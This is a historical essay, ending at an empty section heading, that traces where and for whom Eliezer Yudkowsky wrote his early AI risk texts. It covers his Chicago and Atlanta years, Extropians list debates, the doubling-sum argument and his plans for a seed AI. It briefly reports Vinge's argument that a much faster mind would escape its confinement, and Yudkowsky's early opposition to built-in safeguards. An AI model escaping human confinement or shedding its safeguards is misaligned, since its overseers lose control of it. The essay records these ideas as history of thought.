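# Where and for Whom Eliezer Yudkowsky Wrote His Early AI Risk Texts, 1996–2008

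## Who was Yudkowsky, and what does it mean to ask where a text was written?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), best known for arguing that machines much smarter than people are likely to kill everyone. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. Three texts stand out in his early writing on the subject. In "Staring into the Singularity", a web essay from November 1996, he urged humanity to reach smarter-than-human minds as fast as possible. "Creating Friendly AI", a book-length text from 2001, is about how to design such a mind to benefit humans and not harm them. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008.

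According to a 2025 New York Times profile, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, Yudkowsky grew up in Chicago and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area only in 2005, nine years after the first essay. The reporter also calls him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher", so readers can easily mistake where these ideas came from. The Oxford imprint may suggest that they came from a university, but Yudkowsky never studied at one.

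### Chicago, a library book and no high school

Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer-built chronology from Timelines. His family were Orthodox Jews. He left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and never went back, DT Next reports, and he taught himself computer science. "I didn't go to college or even high school," he told the journalist Declan McCullagh in an April 2001 email, which Leitl (2001) forwarded in *Fwd: FC: More on Singularity*. Yudkowsky added that he wanted people to judge him by his current work, and that his SAT score at age eleven was not a credential.

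Yudkowsky (2005) recalled in *The ways of child prodigies* that the score was 1410. His parents, he said, never pushed him to be a genius and kept telling him that social skills and life experience mattered more. They were also early adopters of technology, and he writes on his website that he went online young. The family held pro-technology views too, and in *Raised in Technophilia*, on Read the Sequences, he remembered his father saying that today's system would have outlawed the automobile to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers who predicted famine and exhausted resources. So he had taken the side of technology in these arguments well before he had any particular view about AI.

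Yudkowsky became interested in the subject through a book by Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) described taking "True Names" out of a library and reading, on page 47, Vinge's statement that human history would come to "a kind of singularity". He decided on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published his essay and, he admitted, "got large chunks of it wrong".

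"True Names" is the name of both a novella and the collection containing it, but Yudkowsky traced his first encounter with the Singularity to a different story. Twelve days after announcing his essay, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that he had first come across the idea in Vinge's postscript to a story he remembered as "Run, Bookworm, Run!". The story is "Bookworm, Run!", from 1966, and Vinge lists its reprint in the 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers* in *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*. By 2005 Yudkowsky was giving the collection its full title and saying that he had picked it off the shelf at random.

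No source gives an address for Yudkowsky in November 1996, when he was seventeen. The best evidence is an offhand remark in *Re: Will Atlanta change Eliezer?*, where Yudkowsky (2000) answered teasing about his recent move by noting that "my previous place of habitation was Chicago". A month later, in *RELI: My secret is out*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he had hidden his loss of faith from his family for years, and that everyone he had known in Chicago was Jewish. He had kept the rule against using computers on the Sabbath, and had begun posting between Friday night and Saturday night only in the past month. That would fit his having just left an observant home.

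So he grew up in Chicago, and Chicago was his last home before Atlanta. He could have spent some time elsewhere in between, but nothing suggests that he did. Chicago in 1996, probably in his family's home, is an inference, and a fairly safe one. ("Chicago" might of course mean a suburb.)

### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

Two older ideas run through all three texts. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, published the earlier one in the 1960s, and Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the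 first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He didn't develop that condition in the passage. Yudkowsky's later work on Friendly AI, his term for AI that benefits humans and doesn't harm them however capable it becomes, addresses the same problem, but he wanted an AI that would itself want to be friendly rather than a docile one.

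Vinge added that once minds smarter than any human drive progress, people's existing models of the future stop working. He made this argument in a paper he gave in March 1993 at a symposium in Ohio that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. He called the creation of such minds by technology the Singularity, whether it came through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also thought that Good had missed the most disturbing part. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later escape confinement. Rules strict enough to hold it would make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He named human extinction as one possible outcome. Vinge's warning was in print three years before Yudkowsky's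 first essay. Yudkowsky recalled in 1998 that at that point he had been sure the new minds would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive.

### Four meanings of "where"

Someone who asks where a text came from may want to know where its author lived, who published it, whom it addressed or who paid for it. These questions can have different answers for the same text, and the evidence for each differs.

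Remarks from the time are the best evidence of where the author lived, especially casual ones like the joke about Atlanta, in which he had no reason to mislead. Later profiles help but rely on memory. An organisation's records can also help if the author worked there. Timelines gives 2 February 2005 as the date of the institute's move from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area, which matches the year in the New York Times profile.

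The useful question about publication is who could have refused it, and the name in a web address doesn't always show this. Yudkowsky started a mailing list for "Singularitarians" in 1999, and its page later sat on the institute's website. Timelines quotes a notice on that page saying that readers should regard the list as under the control of "the individual Eliezer Yudkowsky". The 1996 essay is a simpler case. In November 1996 he was signing his emails with the address of a Singularity page in a personal directory at tezcat.com, and by September 1998 the address was at pobox.com. He could move or rewrite the page whenever he liked.

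We also need to distinguish the readers an author hopes for from the ones he actually tells. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced his essay as of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth", and particularly to anyone who had heard the words "transhuman" or "Singularity". He posted this on the Extropians list, an email discussion group for transhumanists, who want to use technology to exceed the present limits of body and mind. Almost everyone there would already have known both words. Ten years later Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, circulated his contributions to the Oxford volume and called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", which suggests it was meant for newcomers. But he sent the drafts to eight mailing lists, several of them transhumanist and one for the institute's own volunteers. It is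 harder to establish who read any of the texts, since replies and citations only reveal the readers who wrote something down.

Tax filings, appeals and donors' announcements can show who funded the texts. There is no sign that anyone paid for the 1996 essay. According to Timelines, the institute began accepting donations on 8 April 2001 and released version 0.9 of "Creating Friendly AI" on 18 April. Ten days is too short for public donations to have paid for much of a book-length text. The day after the release, Yudkowsky complained to McCullagh, in the email that Leitl forwarded, that critics were angry at the institute for having no program code while it was begging for funds to start writing some.

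Yudkowsky's employer did have Silicon Valley funding by the time of the Oxford chapter. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations between December 2005 and February 2006, and the fundraiser reached the full amount. Timelines dates the chapter to 2005, but Yudkowsky was still calling it a draft in June 2006. Thiel was therefore funding his employer while the text was open to revision, which falls well short of commissioning it.

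### What an email's clock can and can't show

Email headers offer a small check on where Yudkowsky lived, because many record the sender's local time and its offset from Universal Time. Yudkowsky (1999) sent *Singularitarians policy* on 9 April at 18:40 with an offset of -0500, meaning five hours behind Universal Time. The United States is on daylight saving time in April, when that offset matches the Central zone, which includes Chicago. A second message, *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), has the same offset in June.

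The email to McCullagh of 19 April 2001 has the offset -0400, which is Eastern daylight time and matches Atlanta. The message of 4 June 2006 with the draft chapters has -0700, which is Pacific daylight time and matches California. All these dates fall in the daylight saving months, so seasonal clock changes can't explain the differences. The sequence fits a move from the Midwest to Georgia and then to the West Coast.

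The offset is still only supporting evidence, because it comes from a computer setting that a traveller may not change. Each offset also covers a large area. In April 1999, -0500 would fit Houston as well as Chicago, and most of Indiana, which then stayed on Eastern standard time all year. A computer in Atlanta that had failed to switch to daylight saving time would have produced it too. Similarly, a summer offset of -0700 fits Arizona as well as California. Offsets are better at ruling places out. A correctly set computer in the Bay Area would have recorded -0700 in April 1999, so the -0500 header counts against a California home that year.

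The old list archive evidently stamps every message in its own time zone, so its time stamps don't show where Yudkowsky was writing. The archived announcement of the 1996 essay is stamped 23:05 MST, or Mountain Standard Time, which is Denver's time zone. Anthropy (1997), in *Re: Chicago Extropians*, said he was from Rockford, Illinois, about 90 miles from Chicago, yet his message also has a Mountain time stamp, as does the one Yudkowsky wrote about living in Atlanta. The earliest of the four usable time-zone offsets dates from almost two and a half years after the essay, so the case for Chicago in 1996 rests on what Yudkowsky wrote and on the profile.

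### The three texts side by side

Yudkowsky's home, the venue and the control over the wording all change from one text to the next. He answered to nobody for the 1996 essay, and in 2001 he was writing for an institute he had helped to found. The Oxford chapter had outside editors, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In June 2006 Yudkowsky was asking readers to report gross mistakes in it while he could still submit changes. The table's intended readers for "Creating Friendly AI" come from his email to McCullagh, where he said he wanted to interest people who knew some cognitive science.

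| Text | Date | Author's home | Venue | Intended readers | Who could refuse or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staring into the Singularity" | 18 November 1996, revised later | Chicago (inferred) | Personal web page | Everyone, but especially people who already knew the terms "transhuman" or "Singularity" | Yudkowsky |
| "Creating Friendly AI" | Version 0.9 on 18 April 2001, version 1.0 on 15 June 2001 | Atlanta area | The Singularity Institute's website | People with some knowledge of cognitive science | Yudkowsky and the institute he co-founded |
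| "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" | Drafted 2005–2006, published 2008 | San Francisco Bay Area | Edited volume from Oxford University Press | Readers new to Friendly AI | Yudkowsky, the volume's two editors and the press |

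## What did "Staring into the Singularity" argue, and who read it?

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky announced two web pages. He said the first, "Staring into the Singularity", was meant to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". It also explained why he thought it futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

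The other page, "Algernon's Law", was about improving human brains. The law states that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because evolution would already have adopted a simple change with a net benefit. Yudkowsky didn't take this as a reason to avoid enhancing brains. When a list member objected that people needn't care whether evolution favored an enhancement, he answered that he had spent a whole section of the page making the same point. The page included instructions for producing an "Algernon", a person with some mental abilities raised and others impaired, and he counted himself as one.

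In late 1996, Yudkowsky's preferred route to the Singularity was intelligence enhancement. Two weeks after the announcement, he ranked it first among the things to work on, followed by nanotechnology, faster computers and artificial intelligence. He put AI last because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design it.

Tezcat (in full Tezcatlipoca), which hosted both pages at tezcat.com, was one of several small internet providers in Chicago. Most home users in 1996 dialled in by telephone, so they had good reason to choose a provider they could reach with a local call. The web address is therefore evidence that Yudkowsky lived in or near Chicago that year, though a customer elsewhere could have rented the space. An email he sent in September 1998, seven months before the earliest header discussed above, also has the Central daylight time offset.

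### The Extropians list

Messages to the list went to addresses at extropy.com and extropy.org, the domains of the Extropy Institute, a California nonprofit that the philosopher Max More co-founded. In December 1996, Yudkowsky argued there with Damien Sullivan, who wrote from a Caltech address in Pasadena, and a poster called Hara Ra, who gave a post office box in Santa Cruz. By September 1998 the list's discussions also included the economist Robin Hanson at Berkeley, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had a Melbourne address, and Mitchell Porter, also Australian. Anders Sandberg, a regular, was Swedish. Californians were prominent, but there is no membership roll to show where the readers lived, and these names are too few to estimate the Californian share.

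These readers already shared many of Yudkowsky's beliefs. They discussed what it would cost to revive people frozen after death, and they expected technology to remove many human limits. But plenty of them disliked the idea of the Singularity. In one of the messages Yudkowsky answered on 2 December, a poster insisted that there would be no Singularity, only a posthuman future that people would have to build through critical thinking and hard work. Another poster described a "bi-monthly reaction" of hating the "silly meme".

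Yudkowsky told the list that he was publicising his work, instead of doing it, only until he recovered from a medicine that had switched off his creative abilities. One member warned him that people want to be in control and not be overrun. Yudkowsky saw no honest way to avoid this problem, but he promised to present it nicely ("WE will have powers beyond OUR imagination") and called the warning the only practical advice he had received so far.

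### Which words date from 1996?

Anyone who opens the essay now is probably reading a later revision of the 1996 page. A link catalogue dates *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) to 27 May 2001, the year after Yudkowsky co-founded the institute. Copies from that period mention the institute and link to its website, which the original can't have done.

Yudkowsky also changed the page's forecast of when computers would reach human equivalence. The version Hanson quoted in September 1998 gave a date of around 2035. In the copy quoted by Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, the date is 2021, and Yudkowsky adds that he would personally like to do it sooner.

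The safest evidence for the original version of "Staring into the Singularity" is what Yudkowsky and others wrote at the time, namely the announcement and the passages on smartness and the "Perceptual Transcend" that he pasted into a list message on 3 December 1996. The best-known part of the essay, a calculation about computing speed, is harder to date. Hanson's quotation shows that it was on the page by September 1998. It may well have been there from the start, but a sentence from version 1.2.5 should not be dated to 1996 without other evidence.

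### The doubling sum

The calculation in "Staring into the Singularity" starts from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky pointed out that this happens because researchers and technicians find ways to make computers faster, not because of a physical law. So he asked what would happen once computers as capable as those researchers did the work.

Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so they can fit the next two years of work ("two subjective years") into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

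2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, the machines are 2^*n* times as fast and 4 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) years have passed. Ten doublings make them 1,024 times as fast, with about a day and a half left of the four years. At each doubling, the speed equals 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. This goes to infinity at *t* = 4, a point mathematicians call a singularity. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

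The result depends heavily on each doubling needing the same amount of thought. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the series becomes 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ... and adds up to eight years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two calendar years and there is no explosion.

The projection reaches infinity only if thinking is also the only thing that takes time. If building and testing a new generation of chips takes six months however fast its designers think, doublings come at most twice a year, which is very fast growth but never reaches infinity in a finite time. The designers also have to get the new chips immediately, and physics has to allow unlimited speed. It almost certainly doesn't, so nobody can take the infinity literally. Yudkowsky nevertheless called the projection pessimistic, because it assumes that the machines get faster without thinking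 any better.

### Smartness and the Perceptual Transcend

Yudkowsky cared much more about quality. In the passage he copied to the list on 3 December, he described smartness as a measure of what a mind sees as obvious, what it sees as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. These depend on "semantic primitives", the basic pieces a mind thinks with, which it combines into larger structures. He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the one between P and NP in complexity theory, roughly the gap between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose answers it can check quickly. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to solve.

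"Staring into the Singularity" describes a Perceptual Transcend as what happens when the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. Everything the earlier generation could understand becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could invent becomes obvious. According to the essay, a mind one such step above humans would see all human knowledge at once, as a person sees a picture.

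Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer given enough computing power, since a machine could automate the old structures and treat them as primitives. He left open whether qualitatively new kinds of thought would appear on top of them. If they didn't, he said, combining the new primitives in the old ways would still produce a "Power", his word for a superintelligence. He said he had invented the concept in "maybe thirty seconds" and assumed the Powers could do better. He offered it as a model of one possible Singularity, not as a forecast.

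The Interim Meaning of Life follows from this picture. Yudkowsky couldn't work out what life was for. He reasoned that much smarter minds would have a better chance, so the sensible thing to do in the meantime was to create them. This argument favors creating them quickly, and gives no reason for caution unless they might do something terrible with their intelligence.

### "The Powers will be ethical"

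Yudkowsky didn't think they would. He told the list that it could leave several questions until after the Singularity, including whether the Powers would be ethical, because all anyone needed to know for now was "of course". The danger he did mention was nanotechnology, which he expected to turn the Earth into "gray goo" if it arrived without enhanced people to handle it.

The next day Yudkowsky explained that there were "20K of thinking about goal-based cognitive architectures" behind the claim. The reasoning in that message runs roughly as follows:

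1. A mind with goals can ask what justifies each of them. Most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. In humans these chains mostly end in goals that evolution or upbringing supplied, and nothing justifies those.
3. A mind smart enough to question all its goals will look for one that justifies itself, which Yudkowsky called the Meaning of Life.
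4. Such a goal would be the same for every mind.
5. A Power will act on it, or on the search for it, even against the goals its builders gave it.
6. Human lives have meaning by this standard, so the Powers won't kill people.

He knew some of this was shaky. He wrote that the Powers would be ethical "depending on" whether the Meaning could override built-in goals. He described his belief that human lives have meaning as "not all faith, but the rest is unpublished". If human lives had no meaning, he said, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

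Yudkowsky gave up the last step of this argument first. By September 1998 he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart, perhaps for simple efficiency. He wanted the Singularity anyway. He later gave up the more important premise, that a mind able to discover what is right would therefore do it.

While he held that premise, it led him to advise against safeguards. He called it a very good reason not to "screw around with Laws of Robotics", built-in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, because such rules could backfire badly. A reader who took the essay and these messages at face value would have tried to build a superintelligence quickly, without interfering with its goals.

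### What the list made of it

Sullivan attacked the claim that the Powers would be incomprehensible. He pointed Yudkowsky to the imaginary programming languages in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book they both admired. BlooP can run only loops with a fixed limit. FlooP has no such limit and can compute anything computable. GlooP is supposed to be more powerful still, but there seems to be nothing left for it to compute. Sullivan suggested that perhaps humans are already like FlooP, and a Power would invent things far faster without thinking anything that people couldn't in principle follow.

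Yudkowsky answered that this made practically no difference if humans would need billions of years to simulate a Power's thoughts. Sullivan replied that Yudkowsky had just conceded the point, since a dog's mind could run for a billion years without reaching human thought. Sullivan was right that Yudkowsky had given up the claim that Powers are incomprehensible in principle, but humans still could not follow a Power's thoughts in practice, because nobody has a billion years.

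The argument about ethics got a worse reception. Sullivan replied "I care" to the remark about spare atoms, and he asked how Yudkowsky could assume that a Power that found the Meaning would be ethical when Yudkowsky had no idea what the Meaning was.

Another member, Eric Watt Forste, argued that "self-justifying" has no content, because justification is a relation between two different things. If anything could justify itself, he said, everything could. Yudkowsky dismissed most of this as an argument one could make with any word. Forste's second step seems too quick, but defining a self-justifying goal doesn't show that one exists.

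Yudkowsky also weakened the argument himself. When a critic said that life has many meanings, Yudkowsky replied "Name five", but in the next line he said he wouldn't be surprised if there were several distinct classes of self-justifying goals. In that case, two Powers could question all their goals and reach different conclusions, and people might matter in only one of them. The same critic complained that Yudkowsky's measure of smartness measured nothing. Yudkowsky proposed the SAT for tracing single causal links ("I don't know why") and perhaps a Rubik's Cube for visual thinking.

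Others thought the essay sounded religious. Hara Ra quoted Yudkowsky on the Powers' search for meaning and observed that it became theology if one substituted "God" for "Powers". Another complaint was that the Singularity could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". This baffled Yudkowsky in 1996, since he was urging people to get to work. Then a professor he knew, who was working on more efficient chickens, read the essay, liked it and wondered whether to retire, because he thought everything he did would become obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by pointing out that the chickens would feed people who might help bring the Singularity about. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) admitted that the critics had been right, and credited the objection, from memory, to Sandberg.

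### Hanson's 1998 discussion

The essay got closer scrutiny two years later, in a discussion that was officially about Vinge. Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky, but I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who were also invited, did not. Vinge replied, and Hanson (1998) invited everyone on the Extropians list to join two weeks of open debate in September, in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*.

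On 18 September Hanson quoted the doubling sum and called it the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. He then asked what was supposed to set the doubling time. If it was all the thinking humanity does, doubling times should have tracked the tripling of the world's population since 1930, and they hadn't. If it was the thinking that goes into computer hardware, the number of people in that field had grown without a matching fall in doubling times, and he didn't expect that doubling their number the next year would halve the doubling time.

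Yudkowsky replied in under three hours and largely stopped defending the sum. He said he had intended it as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and that it did "not describe a plausible situation". He also said that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as people. He still maintained that once technology can improve intelligence, progress feeds on itself and speeds up enormously.

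But feedback alone doesn't determine how fast progress goes. Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this loop might well stay exponential without becoming explosive. Hanson explained in his written comment that this is because people make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder as they get better at it. Computers had made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law. More added that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments and would need money and other people's cooperation. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June, Hanson (1998) had estimated from historical trends that the economy might switch to a much faster kind of growth in roughly another century and a half.

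In this exchange, Yudkowsky mostly expressed confidence. He thought that with hardware equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. This reversed his 1996 position that AI was too hard for an unenhanced human to design. His best answer would have been a model of how much harder each improvement gets, a question he returned to in the Oxford chapter.

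Nick Bostrom, later one of the Oxford volume's editors, challenged the ethical argument most directly. He wrote that a superintelligence would have whatever values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and that there was no reason to expect it to rebel in favour of a worthier goal once it was smart enough. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build it. In a comment in the same collection, Yudkowsky acknowledged that if morality is arbitrary and a product of evolution, he could be "suicidally wrong". He decided to take the chance because he ranked rational goals, even hypothetical ones, above arbitrary ones.

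Hanson was also bothered by where such claims appeared. When Yudkowsky named the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler as allies, Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity* why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had gone through editorial review. The question was fair, since Yudkowsky had published his essay on a web page that no editor had seen. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) put part of the discussion into print 15 years later, in *The Transhumanist Reader*. Yudkowsky isn't among its eight listed authors.

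People outside the list continued to read the essay. Papworth, who wrote about online communities, quoted the doubling sum on her blog in 2005, next to a joke forecast that a third of the world's population would be Elvis impersonators by 2019. In 2023 the programmer George Hotz included the essay among five links that had shaped how he thinks. He recommended version 1.2.5.

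## How did mailing-list essays lead to an institute in Atlanta?

During the 1998 debate about Vinge, Max More challenged the claim that an AI as smart as a person would lead to a much smarter one. Yudkowsky tried to list everything that would affect how such an AI developed, and realised that the list needed its own web page. He announced the page, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to the Extropians list on 7 September in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 1998). It was only half finished, but he wanted people to have it for the debate.

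The page was about how to build a seed AI, an AI that starts below human level but can redesign itself repeatedly, using its improved ability each time. After writing in 1996 about why people should want smarter minds, he was now trying to work out how to program one. The last section he listed was headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", so he still opposed built-in rules. Anyone could read the page, though few people outside the list would have had a reason to.

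### Recruiting people with money and influence

Yudkowsky started the Singularitarian list in 1999 for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, not just talk about it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, gave three common complaints about the Extropians list: it had too little on what to do now, nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. His first priority was to attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers".

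He approved each subscription himself. Applicants he didn't know had to send him their intended first post, a reason why he should beg them to join, or some other information about themselves. He was looking for time, brains, influence or money, and he said openly that the standards wouldn't be fair. Singularity enthusiasts had plenty of brains but little money, so he would relax the dedication requirement enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Another copy of the announcement, *LIST*, includes the posts he planned to write, among them some business ideas and a piece on the commercial potential of his AI designs.

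The rules barred philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. A member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but anyone who wanted a full argument had to go back to the Extropians list. This made sense for a list about practical projects, but it also meant that the people Yudkowsky most wanted to fund or build a superintelligence would meet where they couldn't argue at length about whether to build it.

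Timelines and the list's own charter both date the list to 11 March 1999, but the charter almost certainly has the wrong month. It gives the day as a Sunday, but 11 March was a Thursday. Yudkowsky announced the list on 5 April and asked people not to post until 11 April, which was a Sunday.

### A race against nanotechnology

Later that April, Yudkowsky wrote in his notes that he might be able to map out the full path to the Singularity. In June he told the Extropians list that he had begun a document connecting the existing software industry to "Coding a Transhuman AI". On 1 September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how the Extropy Institute and a similar California nonprofit, the Foresight Institute, had found their first members and money. He said readers could guess why he wanted to know.

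Yudkowsky announced the result, "The Plan to Singularity", on 1 January 2000 (Yudkowsky 2000, *SITE*). The plan was on his personal web pages, and its single-file version was 403 kilobytes, about the length of a book. He later wrote, in notes added to a copy dated April 2001 (version 1.0.10), that much of it had become obsolete (Yudkowsky 2000, *The Plan to Singularity*). Other sentences in that copy may also be later than the original, but its main headings and target date match the announcement.

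The target was a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he still saw nanotechnology, not AI, as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He meant machines that could build things molecule by molecule. He worried more about a war than about an accident with self-copying machines. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture.

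He estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. AI had to arrive ten years early to come first. He thought this was possible because AI was relatively easy to invest in and to speed up, while uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to accelerate. The case for haste depended on these guesses of his, and nobody had built nanotechnological weapons by 2010.

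Yudkowsky also gave a formal rule for choosing between actions. Multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, and another leads to 20% and 45%. Let *S* be the value of a Singularity and *W* the cost of a war, and count everything else as zero. The totals are

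0.50*S* − 0.30*W* and 0.45*S* − 0.20*W*.

The second action is better if 0.10*W* is more than 0.05*S*, that is, if the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

He said he never did the arithmetic and instead relied on rules of thumb drawn from it. But the example treats a Singularity as a single good outcome, with no separate entry for a superintelligence that kills everyone. His definition of failure has a similar gap. He defined it as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently prevents the Singularity. He added that billions of deaths would "probably" count as at least a partial failure.

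### Free software and an AI industry

Yudkowsky didn't think one team with a realistic budget could write a mind, so he wanted to copy the growth of the Web. A small group would write a core system called Aicore and release it as open-source software, which anyone can read, use and improve. The core would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction, and companies and volunteers would add modules for particular subjects. A module for cash flow, for example, would let the system represent the elements of a problem, notice simple facts about them, understand their purpose and invent solutions.

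He thought companies would use all this to make software more cheaply. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so an AI that helped programmers find bugs could make a lot of money. An AI that was good with source code would also be a step closer to one that could rewrite itself. Once an industry had improved the technology, a separate project would use it to build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

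Yudkowsky had little evidence that this could work in ten years. He recognised only one serious attempt at a whole artificial mind, Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new ideas in games and circuit design. He found it "oddly comforting" that there was no long history of failure. He also had not finished designing Flare, the programming language that was supposed to make the later stages possible.

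### Programmers and "rich Singularitarians"

Yudkowsky wrote the Plan for readers who already knew what the Singularity was and wanted it to happen. He divided writing on the subject into three steps. First-step documents were for people who had never heard of it, second-step documents were the websites that interested readers would visit next, and third-step documents were for people who kept reading. He put "Staring into the Singularity" in the second step, and the Plan and "Coding a Transhuman AI" in the third. He thought an author could leave alarming things out of a first-step article, but readers who went on to the full story shouldn't feel that the author had lied to them.

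Yudkowsky therefore wrote the Plan for potential colleagues, and in it he told them whom else to persuade. The easiest path, he wrote, needed "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", open-source programmers who believed in seed AI, and chief executives who didn't object to using AI. It also needed supercomputer suppliers who either believed in the project or chose to ignore it, and politicians who left it alone. He doubted this was achievable, because it would work only if almost nobody outside a technology-loving minority heard about the Singularity and believed it. He wanted to start with readers of the technology site Slashdot, the magazine *Mondo 2000* and two science fiction magazines. He guessed that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful recruit.

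Yudkowsky expected nearly all the early money to come from private foundations and wealthy individuals, most of them in Silicon Valley, and hoped that Silicon Valley's millionaires would later become the main donors. He estimated that a nonprofit would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. Venture capital was unsuitable because investors would probably insist on owning the technology, which would rule out the free software.

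Yudkowsky was probably still living in Chicago, not Silicon Valley, when he wrote the Plan. He had given up on approaching well-known people directly, because most of them didn't want strangers to call, and he hoped they would read an article and contact him. The Singularitarian cause, he wrote, "began in cyberspace and, as yet, has no physical basis", and the most likely board members lived all over the world. He had looked into California's rules for nonprofits, which seemed to allow online board meetings. But the Plan mentions offices in Silicon Valley only for the stage when the institute has at least $100 million or so.

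He wanted money and programmers from Silicon Valley, but he did not want its donors to control the AI's design or decide its goals. He feared that a board of funders would lose their nerve when the seed AI was almost ready to run, or would demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". To guard against this, he wanted staff to be free to leave with the code and start again elsewhere.

In January 2000 he didn't have the money. He wrote that he had been "volunteering" websites for three years and would soon have to go very part-time unless someone funded him. This is good evidence that nobody had paid him to write anything up to and including the Plan.

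### The Principles and SL4

On the same day, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian in *The Singularitarian Principles* as someone who thinks that creating a greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to make it happen, rather than simply expecting it. He wrote the text to give existing Singularitarians a stronger sense of community and a summary of their beliefs to show other people. He published it as a public web page and claimed no special authority to decide who qualified.

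He was strict about two of the conditions. A Singularitarian had to aim for the Singularity through technology, not magic or destiny, and had to be willing to share everyone else's fate. A person who wanted to become the first superhuman mind and leave humanity behind didn't qualify, but someone who believed that the first group to build an AI would control the universe did qualify if they would accept another Singularitarian getting there first.

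In the surviving version, revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky kept his 1998 doubt about whether an ethical superintelligence would spare people. If it didn't, he suggested, the superintelligence might be right and people wrong. The same passage mentions Friendly AI, so he probably rewrote at least part of it after January 2000.

SL4, the mailing list on superintelligence, carried its first email on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines. The name is short for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky used shock levels to rank the technologies that people could contemplate comfortably, and he put superintelligence at the fourth level. In the Plan he had advised against describing such technologies in detail to newcomers below level two, but anyone joining SL4 would have known from its name to expect them. Timelines mentions no admission rules like those of the Singularitarian list.

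### The institute in Atlanta

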